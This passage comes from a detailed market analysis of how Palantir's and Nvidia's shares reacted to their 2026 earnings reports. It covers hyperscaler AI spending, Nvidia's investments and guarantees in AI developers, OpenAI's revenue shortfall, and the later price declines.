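Options AI lists how Palantir's shares changed after each report, from one closing price to the next, and has the same list for Nvidia up to February. With Nvidia's fall in May added, the last four reactions are:

| Results published in | Palantir | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | +7.85% | −0.79% |
| November 2025 | −7.94% | −3.15% |
| February 2026 | +6.85% | −5.46% |
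| May 2026 | −6.93% | −1.77% |

Palantir's fall in May fits this record. After its last four reports, its shares moved by between 6.8% and 8%, twice up and twice down. Over 20 reports since August 2021, they rose ten times and fell ten times, by an average of 15%. Only two of those moves were smaller than the one in May.

Palantir's share price reactions to earnings had been getting smaller before the results, although Barchart told its readers they were getting larger. Barchart's own table shows an average change of 18.2% over the four reports from May 2024 to February 2025, and 8.7% over the next four. Option traders' expectation of roughly 10% was more accurate than the long-run average.

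Closing prices show that Nvidia's shares had now fallen after four reports in a row, though news outlets disagreed about whether it was three or four. Wealth Professional's *Nvidia revenue jumps but shares slide for third time after earnings* describes declines after each of the previous three reports, which would make May the fourth, despite the headline. Schaeffer's *Nvidia Earnings Are Out* (2026) described the shares as heading for a fourth straight loss. The count is easy to get wrong because the fall in August was less than 1%, and in November the shares rose sharply in the morning before closing lower, down 3.15% from the previous close according to FXEmpire.

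Nvidia's four falls in a row could be luck. If each reaction were a coin toss, four tosses would all come up tails one time in 16, which is unusual but not enough to rule out chance. Commentators also noticed the run only after it had happened, so it is more relevant how likely such a run is anywhere in Nvidia's record. In 21 coin tosses, one for each report since May 2021, the chance of at least one run of four tails is about 50%.

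The four falls also cost shareholders less than they seem to. They compound to a loss of about 11%, which an investor could have avoided by selling before each report and buying back a day later. An investor who held the shares for the year before the May results gained nearly 70%.

### Palantir's shares fell on a day when the market rose

Palantir's fall is harder for this view to explain. Its shares lost 6.9% while the S&P 500 set a record, and its abnormal return was more than twice its usual daily variation. The broader market can't have caused that, so investors must have been reacting to something about Palantir or companies like it.

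Large price changes are normal on a results day, even when the news is mixed, because investors learn more about a company that evening than in most months. By that standard, Palantir's fall was slightly smaller than expected, so its $24 billion loss doesn't by itself show that something extraordinary happened. But this doesn't explain why the price fell rather than rose, since options had implied that a rise of the same size was about as likely.

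The S&P 500 may also be the wrong comparison. Chipmakers drove much of the market's rise on 5 May, but Palantir is a software company. According to Schwab Network's preview, software companies' shares had been losing momentum because investors worried that AI would disrupt their businesses. If those shares fell on 5 May, part of Palantir's abnormal return reflects a decline across its industry. An event study using an index of software companies would measure that part.

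Palantir's fall was ordinary in size, since its shares had fallen by slightly more in November and risen by almost as much in February. This weakens the case for a dramatic cause, but the fall still needs an explanation. The high share price, disappointed hopes and slower growth in contracts all remain possible causes.

### A small reaction to a large beat

A small change in price can be the net result of larger, opposing effects. Nvidia's guidance was $4 billion above the consensus, which might have been expected to lift the shares. If the guidance alone would have added 5% and the shares fell 1.8%, something else took away nearly 7%.

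Nvidia's shares had also fallen after its February results, even though revenue beat estimates by about $3 billion and guidance by about $5 billion. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley called the results a historic performance for a chip company and found the muted reaction surprising, according to Morningstar's *Why Nvidia's stock is falling despite a historic earnings beat*. He thought the debates about Nvidia's shares concerned the longer term.

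Suppose investors had believed the consensus, then raised their profit forecasts by 4.6% to match the new guidance. With the share price down 1.8%, the forward price-to-earnings ratio would have fallen by about 6% (0.982 ÷ 1.046 = 0.94). Investors would have been paying less for each dollar of expected profit, perhaps because they doubted that the profits would last. If they had already expected guidance of about $91 billion, the ratio fell by only 1.8% and the fall needs no special explanation.

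Option traders seem to have been optimistic about Nvidia. In the two weeks around the results, they traded about 32 million calls and 13 million puts, according to Schaeffer's. Reuters described one purchase of 25,000 call spreads, a bet that the shares would reach $260 by the start of June. These trades make it more likely that investors had expected much more than the consensus, although every option has a seller as well as a buyer.

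A small reaction can also be a sign of maturity. Daniel Newman, the chief executive of Futurum, told the *Financial Times* that Nvidia was becoming more like Apple, "a safe place to invest". Melissa Otto of the data firm Visible Alpha said the years of massive upward revisions to forecasts might be over, with revenue growth expected to slow to about 36% in the next financial year. When analysts can forecast a company's results fairly well, the results contain less news and the shares should move less. That fits Nvidia's record, since its shares jumped 24% in May 2023 and now move by a few per cent. It doesn't explain why the last four reactions were all falls, but coin tosses would produce such a run half the time, so it may not need explaining.

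## Whether spending on AI can keep growing

Whether Nvidia's shares were cheap or expensive in May depends mostly on spending on AI, because data centres account for about 93% of the company's sales (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Will the buyers of AI equipment earn enough from it to keep raising their purchases as fast as Nvidia's share price requires?

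The question matters less for Palantir, which doesn't sell data-centre equipment.

### How much growth the price required

A rough calculation shows how fast spending has to grow. Nvidia was worth about $5.3 trillion after its fall on 21 May. Suppose its shareholders want to earn 10% a year for five years, and investors will then pay 20 times profit for the shares because growth has slowed:

- Market value needed in 2031: $5.31 trillion × 1.1⁵ = $8.55 trillion
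- Yearly profit needed: $8.55 trillion ÷ 20 = $428 billion
- Adjusted profit in the quarter to April, multiplied by four: $182 billion

Profit would have to grow by about 19% a year. If Nvidia kept the same profit margin and the same share of its customers' budgets, those budgets would have to grow just as fast. The hyperscalers would then have to spend about $1.7 trillion in 2031, up from the roughly $725 billion they planned for 2026. Dividends and share buybacks would lower the required growth a little.

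Nvidia's adjusted profit was running at about $259 billion a year by the quarter to October, but an equipment maker can lose its profits quickly. Nvidia can sell more chips only if its customers buy more than they did the year before. If a cloud company buys 100,000 chips every year, its stock of chips keeps growing, but Nvidia's sales to it stay flat.

### From users to Nvidia

In the simplest case, the money reaches Nvidia in three steps:

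1. A person or business pays an AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, for a subscription or for each use.
2. The developer pays a cloud company for the computers that train and run its models.
3. The cloud company buys chips and networking equipment from Nvidia.

The cloud company may be a hyperscaler or a "neocloud", a smaller firm such as CoreWeave that specialises in AI. Hyperscalers also use the chips for their own products, so revenue from advertising and online shopping pays for some of the chips.

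Cloud companies have to pay for chips long before users have paid enough to cover the cost, so investors provide much of the money. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that venture capital funding for AI had exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026. Nvidia estimates that about 70% of such funding goes on computing, which would be $280 billion, compared with Nvidia's total revenue of $178 billion in the two quarters to July. Developers will spend the $280 billion over a longer period, but it is enough that Nvidia's sales can grow for some time on investors' money, regardless of how much users pay.

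### The hyperscalers' plans

The plan for roughly $725 billion, which King reported in May, has barely changed. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the companies' forecasts of their capital spending for 2026. In billions of dollars, and taking the middle of the range where a company gave one, the forecasts were:

| Forecast made in | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
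| January | 200 | 180 | 125 | 140+ (estimate) | 645+ |
| July | 220 | 200 | 137.5 | 175 | 732.5 |
| October | 220 | 200 | 140 | 170 | 730 |

Microsoft lowered its figure because other companies delivered capacity late, so the cut isn't a sign of weaker demand. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They have hinted at further increases, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

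Nvidia's Kress gave higher figures, saying the five largest hyperscalers would spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Her total covers one more company and may also include more kinds of spending. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports a FactSet estimate of about $800 billion that includes finance leases and customers' prepayments.

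Spending would rise by 37% in 2027 under Fitzgerald's forecast and by about 63% under Nvidia's. Both rates are well above 19%, so the doubt is more about how long such growth can last than about next year.

### Can the buyers afford it?

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. The four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow was $62 billion in the year to September, down 70% from a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year.

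Raising their spending by $270 billion in 2027, to $1 trillion, would require the four companies to borrow or draw on their savings unless their operations bring in roughly $210 billion more than they do now. Advertising may not help as much as it used to. Google's search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first and below the 15% analysts had expected.

An investment can be good even if it makes free cash flow negative at first, since any profitable factory costs money before it earns any. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity was here now and "we can fund this plan". He may be right about Amazon, but Nvidia's prospects depend on how much the equipment earns once it is running.

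Google's accounts help with a rough estimate of how much it has to earn. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking, which usually last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40. Suppose all four companies divide $730 billion in the same way, their data centres last 20 years and they want a return of 10% a year. The purchases they make in 2026 would then have to earn this much every year, after the cost of electricity and staff:

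| Servers last | Needed for servers | Needed for data centres | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $109 billion | $30 billion | $139 billion |
| 4 years | $150 billion | $30 billion | $180 billion |
| 3 years | $191 billion | $30 billion | $221 billion |

Equipment bought in 2027 would need to earn a similar return on top of that. The totals are somewhat higher than spending on AI alone, because the companies also build other things. Amazon's capital spending was $79 billion in the third quarter, of which its cloud business accounted for $51 billion.

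Nobody outside these companies can yet say whether they will earn that much. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) quotes Bill Birmingham of the investment firm Rex Financial, who wrote in August that customers' return on AI was "still unknown". Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Meta told investors that its AI agent, Muse, needs a lot of computing, but that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That would let Muse become profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale", which implies that it isn't profitable now.

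### Nvidia's forecasts and supply commitments

Nvidia has estimated that Blackwell and Rubin, its two latest generations of chips, will bring in $1 trillion of revenue through 2027. In August, it forecast that its total revenue would grow by 70% in the financial year to January 2028, compared with the 44% analysts had expected. It raised the forecast to about 75% in November, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

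TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* reports that the company expects revenue of $130 billion in the current quarter. If Nvidia meets that guidance, its revenue for this financial year will be about $424 billion, and 75% growth would bring next year's to $741 billion. The two-year total would be nearly $1.2 trillion, including sales of products other than Blackwell and Rubin.

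Some of this growth will come from higher prices. Birmingham wrote that Nvidia was charging customers about 15% more to cover the rising cost of memory chips. If that increase applied to everything Nvidia sells, revenue growth of 75% would mean only 52% more equipment (1.75 ÷ 1.15 = 1.52). Customers would also earn a lower return on each purchase, unless the new chips' better performance makes up for the higher price, as Nvidia says it does.

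Nvidia has promised to buy more parts to meet this demand. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory, Kress said in a statement quoted by Jon Peddie Research. By November they had reached $390 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

At the profit margin Nvidia expects, its products would cost about $204 billion to make next year, so its $390 billion in commitments would cover a little under two years of production. If revenue stayed at this year's level instead, they would last more than three years, and Nvidia might have to pay for parts it couldn't use. The commitments show that Nvidia's managers believe their customers' forecasts, but don't make those forecasts any more likely to come true. They would also make a fall in demand much more expensive for Nvidia.

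### How an investment can return as a sale

Critics also worry that Nvidia is paying for its own growth. Nvidia reported that it bought $18.6 billion of unlisted securities, mainly stakes in private companies, in the quarter to April, up from $0.6 billion a year earlier. The purchases used 38% of the quarter's free cash flow. Nvidia's holdings of these securities rose from $22.3 billion to $43.4 billion in three months. By August, it had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI developers.

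Here is how such an investment can come back to Nvidia, with invented numbers:

- Nvidia pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI developer.
- The developer pays $7 billion of this to a cloud company for computing.
- The cloud company spends $5 billion of that on Nvidia's chips.
- The chips cost $1.25 billion to make, so Nvidia makes a gross profit of $3.75 billion.

Nvidia has reported $5 billion of sales before any user has paid. It has $6.25 billion less cash than before, and it owns shares in the developer. If the developer attracts enough paying users, the shares gain value and their payments fund the next order. If the developer fails, the shares are worthless, the orders stop and Nvidia has lost that cash.

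Nvidia's shareholders could lose far more. After tax at 16%, the profit on those chips is $3.15 billion. If investors expected Nvidia to earn that every year and paid 26 times profit for its shares, as they did in May, they would add $82 billion to its market value. A $10 billion investment could therefore raise Nvidia's market value by much more than $10 billion until the orders stopped.

So far, this direct route accounts for only a small part of Nvidia's sales. At the same ratio, $50 billion of investment would return as $25 billion of sales, or 6% of this year's revenue.

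Nvidia's guarantees are a bigger worry. The company could have to pay up to $108.5 billion if its partners don't meet their obligations, according to Gerut. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* links up to $105 billion of this to a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use. Nvidia also promises to pay some neoclouds for a minimum share of their capacity, which helps them borrow. In return, it receives part of their rental revenue above that minimum.

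The venture investor Tunguz (2026) added up Nvidia's supply commitments, guarantees, leases and stakes in AI companies and got $581 billion. The total is a poor measure of support for customers, because nearly half of it is money Nvidia has promised its suppliers. He also pointed out that Nvidia now waits 60 days for payment on average, up from 45, which he saw as another way to help weaker buyers. Kress, however, said the longer terms were for large orders from customers with good credit ratings.

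Investors reacted in July to reports that Nvidia might give a larger guarantee, of as much as $250 billion, for OpenAI's use of the Ohio site. The yearly cost of insuring $1 million of Nvidia's debt against default rose from $4,000 to $8,200, and its market value fell by $250 billion, by Birmingham's account. The insurance was still cheap, so investors didn't expect Nvidia to go bankrupt. Birmingham thought they saw the guarantee as a sign of weak demand.

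### Nvidia's reply

Kress acknowledged on the August call that "some will call this circular financing" but said Nvidia sees it differently. She argued that AI developers have plenty of customers but are growing faster than their credit ratings allow, because they lack the long record lenders want. Nvidia's investments were a small fraction of its expected free cash flow, and outside lenders still had to judge each project. If a developer couldn't pay, Nvidia could offer the same equipment to someone else.

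Lending to a young customer with real demand can be good business, and Nvidia knows more about that demand than most banks do. But lenders' willingness to lend is less reassuring when Nvidia has guaranteed part of the income, because they can lend safely even if they doubt the project. Kress also said, correctly, that Nvidia wasn't making loans, but a company that guarantees someone else's payments can lose money in much the same way as a lender.

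The argument about reusing equipment matters most. Kress expected AI developers that Nvidia supports financially to provide about a quarter of next year's business, or about $185 billion. If they bought nothing and nobody replaced them, Nvidia would grow 31% instead of 75%. While chips are scarce, other customers would probably buy most of the chips the developers left. But if the developers had stopped buying because users weren't paying enough for AI, other customers would have the same problem and want fewer chips too.

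### Evidence that demand will last

Cloud companies are growing quickly. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48%, according to Chittum. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said demand still exceeded supply. Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue rose 110% in the quarter to October.

Orders also exceed what Nvidia can make. Kress said customers' forecasts were high enough for Nvidia's revenue to double next year, but that supply limited growth to about 70%. She expected the shortage to last until at least January 2028, and put the cloud industry's backlog of signed contracts at more than $2 trillion. But forecasts made during a shortage can overstate demand, because a customer who expects to receive only half of an order has a reason to ask for twice as much, and can cut the order when supplies improve.

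Usage is growing partly because more people use AI agents. Jensen Huang said an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a human user, depending on the task. But more usage doesn't always bring in more money. If customers use five times as much AI and the price falls by 80%, developers earn the same amount.

Nvidia counts nearly 20 young AI companies with annualised revenue of more than $1 billion, up from 13 at the end of 2025. This is better evidence that spending on AI can keep growing than the growth in cloud revenue, some of which comes from AI developers spending their investors' money. But some of the young companies buy AI from larger developers, so adding their revenue to OpenAI's would count some money twice.

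### OpenAI's missing growth

OpenAI is the most worrying case. Its revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. But it ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

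Reports of the shortfall differ slightly. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, says the company had expected nearly 20% more than $50 billion, or about $60 billion. Landymore says $50 billion was 20% below what the company had hoped for, which would make the target $62.5 billion. Both accounts imply a shortfall of about $10 billion or more a year.

OpenAI calculates annualised revenue by combining its subscription sales with a yearly projection of recent usage, not by adding up what it earned over a year. A busy or quiet month can therefore change the figure, and two flat months are a short period to judge from.

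The reason for the slowdown matters more to Nvidia than its size. Landymore mainly blames the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model. If customers went to Anthropic instead, another company will buy the chips and total demand may not fall. Deutscher reports that demand slowed among both businesses and consumers, which would be worse for Nvidia if it slowed for other developers too. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, so investors were still willing to put money into AI, but that doesn't show how much Anthropic's users were paying.

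OpenAI can't sustain its losses for long if its revenue grows slowly. It had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter, spending more than $2 for every dollar of revenue. It has cut the target for its current fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion, which would cover losses at last quarter's rate for about four and a half months.

OpenAI's existing and planned commitments total about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia's equipment. Nvidia expects to earn $25 billion per gigawatt from its Blackwell systems and $40 billion from the newer Vera Rubin ones, so these commitments could bring it $300–480 billion. OpenAI would pay for the computing over many years, but it would still need far more than $50 billion in annual revenue.

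An OpenAI spokesman told the Journal that the world was still "in the very early stages" of realising AI's economic potential. He said the company's advertising business was growing rapidly and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity. The Journal's report contributed to a fall in technology shares on 4 December, although a late regulatory filing also hurt Nvidia's stock.

### Measurements that would settle the question

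To judge whether spending can keep growing, it would help to know how much cash the data centres that opened in 2024 now earn each year, compared with what they cost. If they earn enough to replace their chips and provide a good return, the hyperscalers have a reason to keep buying. The price of renting older chips would also be useful, since it shouldn't fall sharply if the equipment really lasts six years. The hyperscalers' total free cash flow isn't enough to judge by, because it falls whenever they build more, even if their older data centres are very profitable.

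Nvidia could also publish how its customers pay. Suppose it sold $700 billion of equipment in a year, of which customers funded $500 billion from their own operations, $120 billion with ordinary debt and $80 billion with money that Nvidia had invested or guaranteed. If sales then grew by $100 billion, but Nvidia's support funded $90 billion of the increase, demand would be much weaker than total sales suggested. Debt isn't a bad sign by itself, but lenders can stop providing it quickly.

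The best measure for AI developers is revenue from users minus the cost of the computing those users need, because revenue growth means little if each extra dollar of sales costs more than a dollar to serve. Anthropic now has to publish regular accounts as a listed company, and OpenAI will have to do the same if it lists in 2027 as planned.

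## What later results and share prices show

Both companies have published two more quarterly reports since May, and their share prices have moved in opposite directions. Each explanation of the May falls would have led an investor to expect something different:

- If the falls were a warning about AI share prices, prices should have dropped much further at many AI companies, and the shares that cost most relative to sales should have dropped most.
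- If the good results were already in the price, later reactions should have depended on what investors hoped for beforehand. Good results should have lifted shares that had recently fallen.
- If investors had seen weak points in each company, those figures should have got worse.
- If the falls were ordinary, later reports should have brought a mixture of rises and falls of about the usual size.

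A company's business can do well while its shares do badly, so the results come first here and the share prices afterwards.

### The next two reports

| Report | Revenue | Consensus | Guidance for the next quarter | Consensus for that quarter | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir, 3 August | $1.94 billion | $1.81 billion | $2.16 billion | about $2.0 billion | Up 12.5% that evening |
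| Nvidia, August | $96.2 billion | – (own guidance: $91.0 billion) | – | – | Up 6.8% the next day |
| Palantir, 2 November | $2.3 billion | $2.18 billion | $2.64–2.65 billion | $2.46 billion | Down 3.6% that evening |
| Nvidia, 17 November | $115.8 billion | about $109 billion | $130 billion, plus or minus 3% | about $125 billion | Up about 4% that evening, down the next day |

Palantir's August figures come from StockStory's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Surprises With Strong Q2 CY2026, Stock Jumps 12.5%* (2026), and its November figures come from Gerut's *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (2026). The forecasts for Nvidia's November report come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026).

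Evening prices are only a rough guide to the next day's close, as Palantir's fall in May showed.

Palantir raised its 2026 revenue forecast twice, from about $7.66 billion in May to $8.15 billion and then to $8.53 billion in November. The closing share price on 5 May valued the company at 43 times its 2026 revenue based on the May forecast, and 38 times based on the November forecast.

### Palantir's weak points

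Palantir's US commercial revenue grew faster after the small shortfall that several commentators had blamed for the fall in its shares. Growth rose from 133% in the first quarter to 149% in the second and 148% in the third, when US commercial revenue reached $984 million and passed US government revenue for the first time. Growing at a steady rate to meet the company's May forecast would have required only about $870 million that quarter.

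Slower growth in contracts was a better reason for concern. Palantir's total contract value grew by 61% in the first quarter but by only 6% in the third, to $2.9 billion. Its US commercial contract value grew by 11% in the third quarter, to $1.5 billion. The year-earlier quarter was unusually strong, which makes growth look worse than it was. But the value of new contracts also fell relative to revenue, from $1.48 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter to about $1.25 in the third.

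Palantir was still signing more work than it delivered, and its total revenue growth rose from 85% to 93% and then 96%. For 2027, the decline in new contracts relative to revenue matters more. In the US commercial business, new contracts were worth about twice quarterly revenue in the first quarter and about one and a half times in the third. If the ratio falls by as much again over the next two quarters, new contracts there will about equal revenue, and revenue can't keep doubling for long on that basis.

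An investor who sold in May because of the contracts was reacting to a real problem, but it has not yet hurt the company's revenue.

### Nvidia's weak points

In May, commentators worried that rival chips would force Nvidia to lower its prices. Its next two reports showed no sign of this. Nvidia's gross margin was 75.0% in the quarter to July and, on the company's adjusted figures, 74.9% in the quarter to October.

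In November, Nvidia forecast a weaker margin of 71–72% for the quarter to January, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing. Either competition or more expensive memory chips could cause such a drop. Suppose Nvidia sells a product for $100 that costs $25 to make. If memory adds $5 to the cost and Nvidia raises the price by $5, it still earns $75, but its margin falls from 75% to 71.4%.

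The revenue forecast of $130 billion was also less impressive than it looked, because the quarter has an extra week. Dividing by the number of weeks gives a fairer comparison:

| | Quarter to October (13 weeks) | Forecast for the quarter to January (14 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per week | $8.9 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Gross margin | 74.9% | 71.5% |
| Gross profit per week | $6.7 billion | $6.6 billion |

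Revenue per week would grow by about 4%, compared with 12% for total revenue, and gross profit would not grow at all. Analysts probably allowed for the extra week when they forecast $125 billion, and Nvidia usually beats its guidance. Still, this slower growth was a clearer weak point than anything commentators found in the May results.

Nvidia's share of the largest hyperscalers' capital spending may have fallen slightly, as it would if they were using more of their own chips. Revenue from Nvidia's new Hyperscale customer category was $60.1 billion in the quarter to October. Sales to other data-centre customers rose 195% to $47.5 billion, and total data-centre revenue rose 110%, so Hyperscale revenue must have grown by about 71%. The four largest hyperscalers increased their capital spending by 84% over roughly the same period. The comparison is loose, because capital spending includes buildings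 and the Hyperscale category includes other companies.

None of this was in Nvidia's accounts in May. Investors who sold then because of competition would have had to anticipate a change that appeared six months later and may have another cause.

### Similar beats, different reactions

Palantir beat the revenue consensus by 5.9% in May, 6.7% in August and about 6% in November. Its shares fell 6.9% after the first report, rose 12.5% in the evening after the second and fell 3.6% in the evening after the third. The size of the beat clearly explains very little of these moves. The figures also don't support Tiernan Ray's suggestion that Palantir's beats were shrinking, at least since May.

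Supporters of the expectations view would point to the share price before each report. Palantir's shares had fallen as low as $106.37 during the summer and cost about $123 on 21 July. Investors had presumably become less hopeful, so a good report in August surprised them. The shares were far more expensive before the November report, and a similar beat was not enough. La Monica's two technology companies in 2002 followed the same pattern. But Palantir's shares had also fallen by 18% in the months before the May report, and good results didn't help them then.

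Nvidia's August report weakens the best evidence for the expectations view. Vivek Arya had calculated that Nvidia usually beat its own guidance by 7–8%, and in May it beat guidance by less than that. The same happened in August, when revenue was 5.7% above guidance, but this time the shares rose 6.8%. The gain was worth roughly $300 billion, about two and a half times the combined loss in Williams's column.

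The most likely reason is that Nvidia also forecast much faster growth for its next financial year than analysts had expected. The rise fits the idea that prices respond to unexpected news. It also suggests that investors cared more about the following year than about the quarter, and that Arya's estimate is therefore a poor measure of their hopes.

If the expectations view is right, Nvidia's shares should have risen after the November report. They had fallen a long way from their October record, and the company beat the consensus for both revenue and guidance and raised its forecast for the next financial year. The shares rose that evening, but Xinhua reports that they lost their early gain the next day. *Wall Street Schluss* (2026), a German market report, says in its headline that they fell. Perhaps the margin forecast disappointed investors once they had read it. They had other things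 to worry about, including a likely rise in interest rates and the sudden loss of Nvidia's chief executive.

The four reactions were two rises and two falls of normal size, as the ordinary-moves view would predict. Nvidia's 6.8% gain in August, which ended its run of four falls after results, was below the long-run average of 7.6% that Reuters gave in May. Palantir's 12.5% jump was below its own average of 15%. These reactions are only weak evidence for the view, because almost any set of moderate rises and falls would have fitted it.

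### Where the share prices went

Palantir's shareholders recovered their loss within a month. On 29 May, two days after Williams's column appeared, its shares traded at $155.93 in London, almost $10 above their price before the results, according to Twelve Data (2026). They then fell to their summer low before rising to $179.94 on 21 August, according to the price history *Palantir Technologies (PLTR)* (2026). Google listed them at $193.75 in the autumn. When Palantir reported on 2 November, Gerut called it a $430 billion company, which is about $179 a share.

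Nvidia's shares kept drifting down at first, to $199.32 on 24 June, according to Trading Economics' *Nvidia Stock Price Hits 24-week High* (2026). They recovered to a record close on 6 October, then fell steeply. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026) reports that by 19 November they were nearly 40% below that record, which implies that the record was about $242.

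Nvidia closed at about $138.80 on 4 December, 37% below its close on 21 May. (*英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, gave a price of $136.81 that day, when the shares were down 9.14%. They finished down 7.81%.) Nvidia had lost about $1.9 trillion of market value since 21 May, about 16 times the $120 billion in the column.

Nvidia's shares cost about $202 on 2 November, the last date on which the two companies' share prices are easy to compare. That was 8% below their close after the May results, while Palantir's shares were up 32% on the same measure.

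Williams's warning now looks much more accurate for Nvidia than it did in the summer. The decline also spread to other companies, unlike Palantir's fall in May. Gerut reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $505 billion in market value after its October results, including its worst one-day drop on record. Intel's shares fell about 29% in a week. Nvidia's shares had fallen 26% in November by the 28th, which would make it their worst month since April 2022, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026).

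However, the column's measure of a bubble pointed to the wrong company. After the May falls, only Palantir was above the column's threshold of 30 times sales, but its shares were the ones that rose. On 2 November, Palantir was still worth about 59 times its trailing revenue, compared with 62 in May, because its market value had grown almost as fast as its revenue.

The timing was also poor. Anyone who sold Nvidia on 21 May saw the price rise to about 10% above their selling price by October, before the decline proved them right. A seller who bought back at the record high would have done worse than one who never sold.

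The S&P 500 was only 2% lower on 4 December than on 21 May, so a fall in the whole market can't explain Nvidia's loss. Higher interest rates account for a little more of it. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.59% to 5.02%, which lowers today's value of a dollar due in ten years by about 4%.

### Nvidia's price against its profits

Nvidia's profits rose while its share price fell, so the price-to-earnings ratio fell much faster than the price. In May the trailing ratio was 34, which implies a profit of about $6.50 per share over the previous year. In that total, the August report replaced the year-earlier quarter's $1.08 with $2.46, and the November report replaced $1.30 with $2.70.

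| Date | Share price | Profit per share over the past year | Price-to-earnings ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | $219.51 | about $6.50 | 34 |
| 2 November | about $202 | about $7.88 | 26 |
| 4 December | about $138.80 | about $9.28 | 15 |

By 2 November, Nvidia's ratio of share price to profit had fallen by about a quarter, mostly because profits had grown. By 4 December it had fallen by 56%. These profits include gains on Nvidia's stakes in other companies, but the result is the same without them. Using the latest quarter's adjusted profit, annualized, the ratio fell from 29 in May to 13 in December.

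An investor who in May correctly predicted Nvidia's profits and assumed the ratio would stay at 34 would have expected the shares to reach about $315 in December, a gain of more than 40%. Instead, the investor would have lost 37%.

If expectations for Nvidia were too high, they must have been about later years, because its revenue and profit in the next two quarters beat analysts' May forecasts. The December share price could reflect investors' fear that customers will cut their spending, but investors may also want a higher return for owning a risky share.

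Repeating the calculation of how much growth Nvidia's price requires shows how far opinion had moved. In May, profits had to grow by about 19% a year. The same assumptions give a very different answer at the December price, when the company was worth about $3.35 trillion:

- Market value needed in five years: $3.35 trillion × 1.1⁵ = $5.4 trillion
- Yearly profit needed: $5.4 trillion ÷ 20 = $270 billion
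- Adjusted profit in the quarter to October, multiplied by four: $259 billion

Profit now has to grow by less than 1% a year to justify the share price. The price would still be too high if profits halved, as chipmakers' profits have before, but a buyer in December was relying on much less growth than a buyer in May.

### Huang's resignation and the late filing

Some of Nvidia's decline had causes that nobody could have found in its May results. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in mid-November after reports about his personal conduct. The board reinstated him on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). In between, finance chief Colette Kress presented the quarterly results as interim chief executive, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

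Nvidia then missed its 4 December deadline for the 10-Q, the full quarterly report that American companies must file with their regulator. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026) describes the notice Nvidia published instead. In it, the company disclosed "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, the checks meant to keep its accounts accurate. It wrote that senior leaders had failed to report relationships as its code of conduct required, and that investors should no longer rely on its earlier assurances about its controls.

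The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets, is also looking into Nvidia's accounting. The company is re-examining some shipments of restricted products in Taiwan and its accounting for them. It said it intended to file within the extension period, usually five days, but it had not filed when the notice came out.

Nvidia has so far not changed the results it reported in May, and its late filing doesn't mean that those profits were wrong. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told MarketWatch that the notice indicated no misstatement, which "appears to remove the bigger risk". If the reviews led Nvidia to correct its accounts, investors would have to reassess the May results.

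These troubles probably caused less than half of the decline. On 12 November, Nvidia's shares fell to $148.80 at their lowest, most likely in response to Huang's resignation. 每日经济新闻 lists a headline from that day about the fall narrowing to 9.5%, so the low was more than 9.5% below the previous close, which must have been at least $164. The shares had already lost up to $78 from their record of about $242, and they lost about $26 more by 4 December. Roughly three quarters of the decline came before the resignation, although earlier reports about Huang may have contributed to that part.

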